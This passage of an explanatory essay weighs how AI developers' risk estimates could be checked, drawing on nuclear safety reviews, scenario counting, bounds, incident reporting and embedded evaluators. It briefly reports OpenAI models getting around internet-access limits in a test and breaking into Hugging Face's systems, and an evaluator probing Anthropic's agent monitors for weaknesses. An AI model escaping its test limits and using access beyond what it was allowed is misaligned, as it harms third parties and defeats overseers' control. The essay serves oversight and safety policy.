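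Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. The median forecasting specialist gave 0.38 per cent. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Track records would not settle the disagreement, because nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person is worse than one who reports the true figures.

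This is a strong objection to the hope that a second team could settle the total. If the teams agreed, they might share a bias, and if they disagreed, nobody could tell which was right. The objection is much weaker against estimates of single steps, such as whether a novice can complete a laboratory task, which researchers can test in trials. It also applies to developers, because a verdict of "very low" is a probability stated in words and needs the same justification. Nobody could test the totals in WASH-1400 or NUREG-1150 either, but NUREG-1150 still found dangerous cable layouts that WASH-1400 had missed.

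### Time, cost and secrecy

Anthropic released three models in the three months after its August 2026 risk report. At that pace, it would release about 180 in the fifteen years that separated WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. This rules out a full re-derivation for every model, but it is a weaker argument against keeping one outside estimate and updating it, because attack routes and the number of attackers do not change with each release. The workshop participants generally thought that estimates should be updated when there is new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, rather than only on a schedule.

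NUREG-1150 cost $17 million. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's time for a single round of comments and produced no estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that evaluations of the most capable models are expensive and technically complex, and often depend on privileged access. There is also little agreement on what outside assessors should cover or how they should publish the results.

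Some details of an AI risk estimate are dangerous to publish. A good event tree for a biological attack, for example, would show which step stops most attempts, and so where an attacker most needs help. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. These are reasons to limit who sees an estimate, but they don't justify relying on a single one.

Qualified people may be the scarcest resource. The workshop participants said that few experts know both a field such as biology and how AI is developing. The same people keep doing this work. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the company's cyberattack models, the workshop paper and the auditing proposal, and he helped conceive the DeepMind review. The nuclear reviews had the same problem, with Budnitz, Kouts and Loewenstein serving on one after another. If a dozen people do all the checking, they will probably miss some of the same errors.

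### Checks that stop short of a full re-derivation

Developers could publish enough for others to reproduce the calculation. This would catch bad arithmetic and bad methods, such as the square-root model or the river that turned out to exceed the strontium limit, but not a wrong input or a missing scenario. Many AI verdicts also have no calculation to reproduce, so the developer would have to write one first. Some of the workshop participants thought developers should have that duty. To limit misuse, Jackson and colleagues suggest tiers, in which the public sees the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers.

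**Re-deriving only the most influential inputs** would catch wrong or overconfident values with a fraction of the work. If an estimate multiplies four independent inputs with error factors of 2, 2, 3 and 10, the result has an error factor of about 15. Narrowing the last input's factor from 10 to 3 would reduce the result's factor to about 6, while making the other three inputs exact would only reduce it to 10. Jackson and colleagues propose something close to this. They would check the model's estimate of how much AI helps people against trial results before adding those results to the model. The weakness is that outsiders would use the original model to judge which inputs are influential. At Indian Point, hurricanes looked minor until Sandia multiplied their frequency by 20.

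If two teams work without seeing each other's results, each can catch the other's omissions and unusual judgements. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a mild version, in which reviewers map the routes to harm before they read the developer's list. Two separate lists also give a rough measure of completeness. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are about 50 in total, and the two teams have found 46 of them. If only 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams would have missed 42. The method doesn't measure how much risk each scenario adds, and its total is too low if both teams overlook the same things.

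The two teams may produce very different numbers and still agree on which safeguard would help most. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can be more useful for decisions than an accurate total. The NRC took a similar view in 1979, when it let its staff use WASH-1400 to compare designs but not as the main basis for a decision.

**Bounds instead of a single number** would catch false precision. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are poor, analysts should map the accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, and should not be pressed to do more than bound what they cannot quantify. AI risk analysts should say whether a figure is an upper or a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current risk models cover only some scenarios and may therefore give a lower bound. That is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a developer who wants to show that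 an AI model is safe needs an upper bound. If the five scenarios in a risk model together add one attack in 250 years, the total across all scenarios could still be one in 25 years. An honest upper bound may be too high to reassure anyone, but it would show how little the analysts know.

**Incident reporting** would catch scenarios that nobody had listed and safeguards that fail more often than expected. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often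 unreliable. A report can also contain too little to be useful, as the one from Davis-Besse did. The workshop participants pointed to NASA's reporting system for aviation, which exists because companies hesitated to give information directly to their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for people who report in good faith. Reporting works less well for misuse, since attackers do not report their own attacks and most records of cyberattacks leave out whether AI helped.

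None of these checks would reliably reveal a safeguard that exists only on paper, such as the cable separation at Browns Ferry or the filters that Anthropic was not running on its contractors' conversations. **Evaluators who work inside the company** might find one. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to have employee-like access, work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

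Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since committed the company to a continuing arrangement of this kind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised evaluators employee-like access. An Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only to check that they comply with its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An evaluator inside the company can check whether the safeguards work as described, but will learn much less about how many people are trying to misuse a model or how well their targets can defend themselves.
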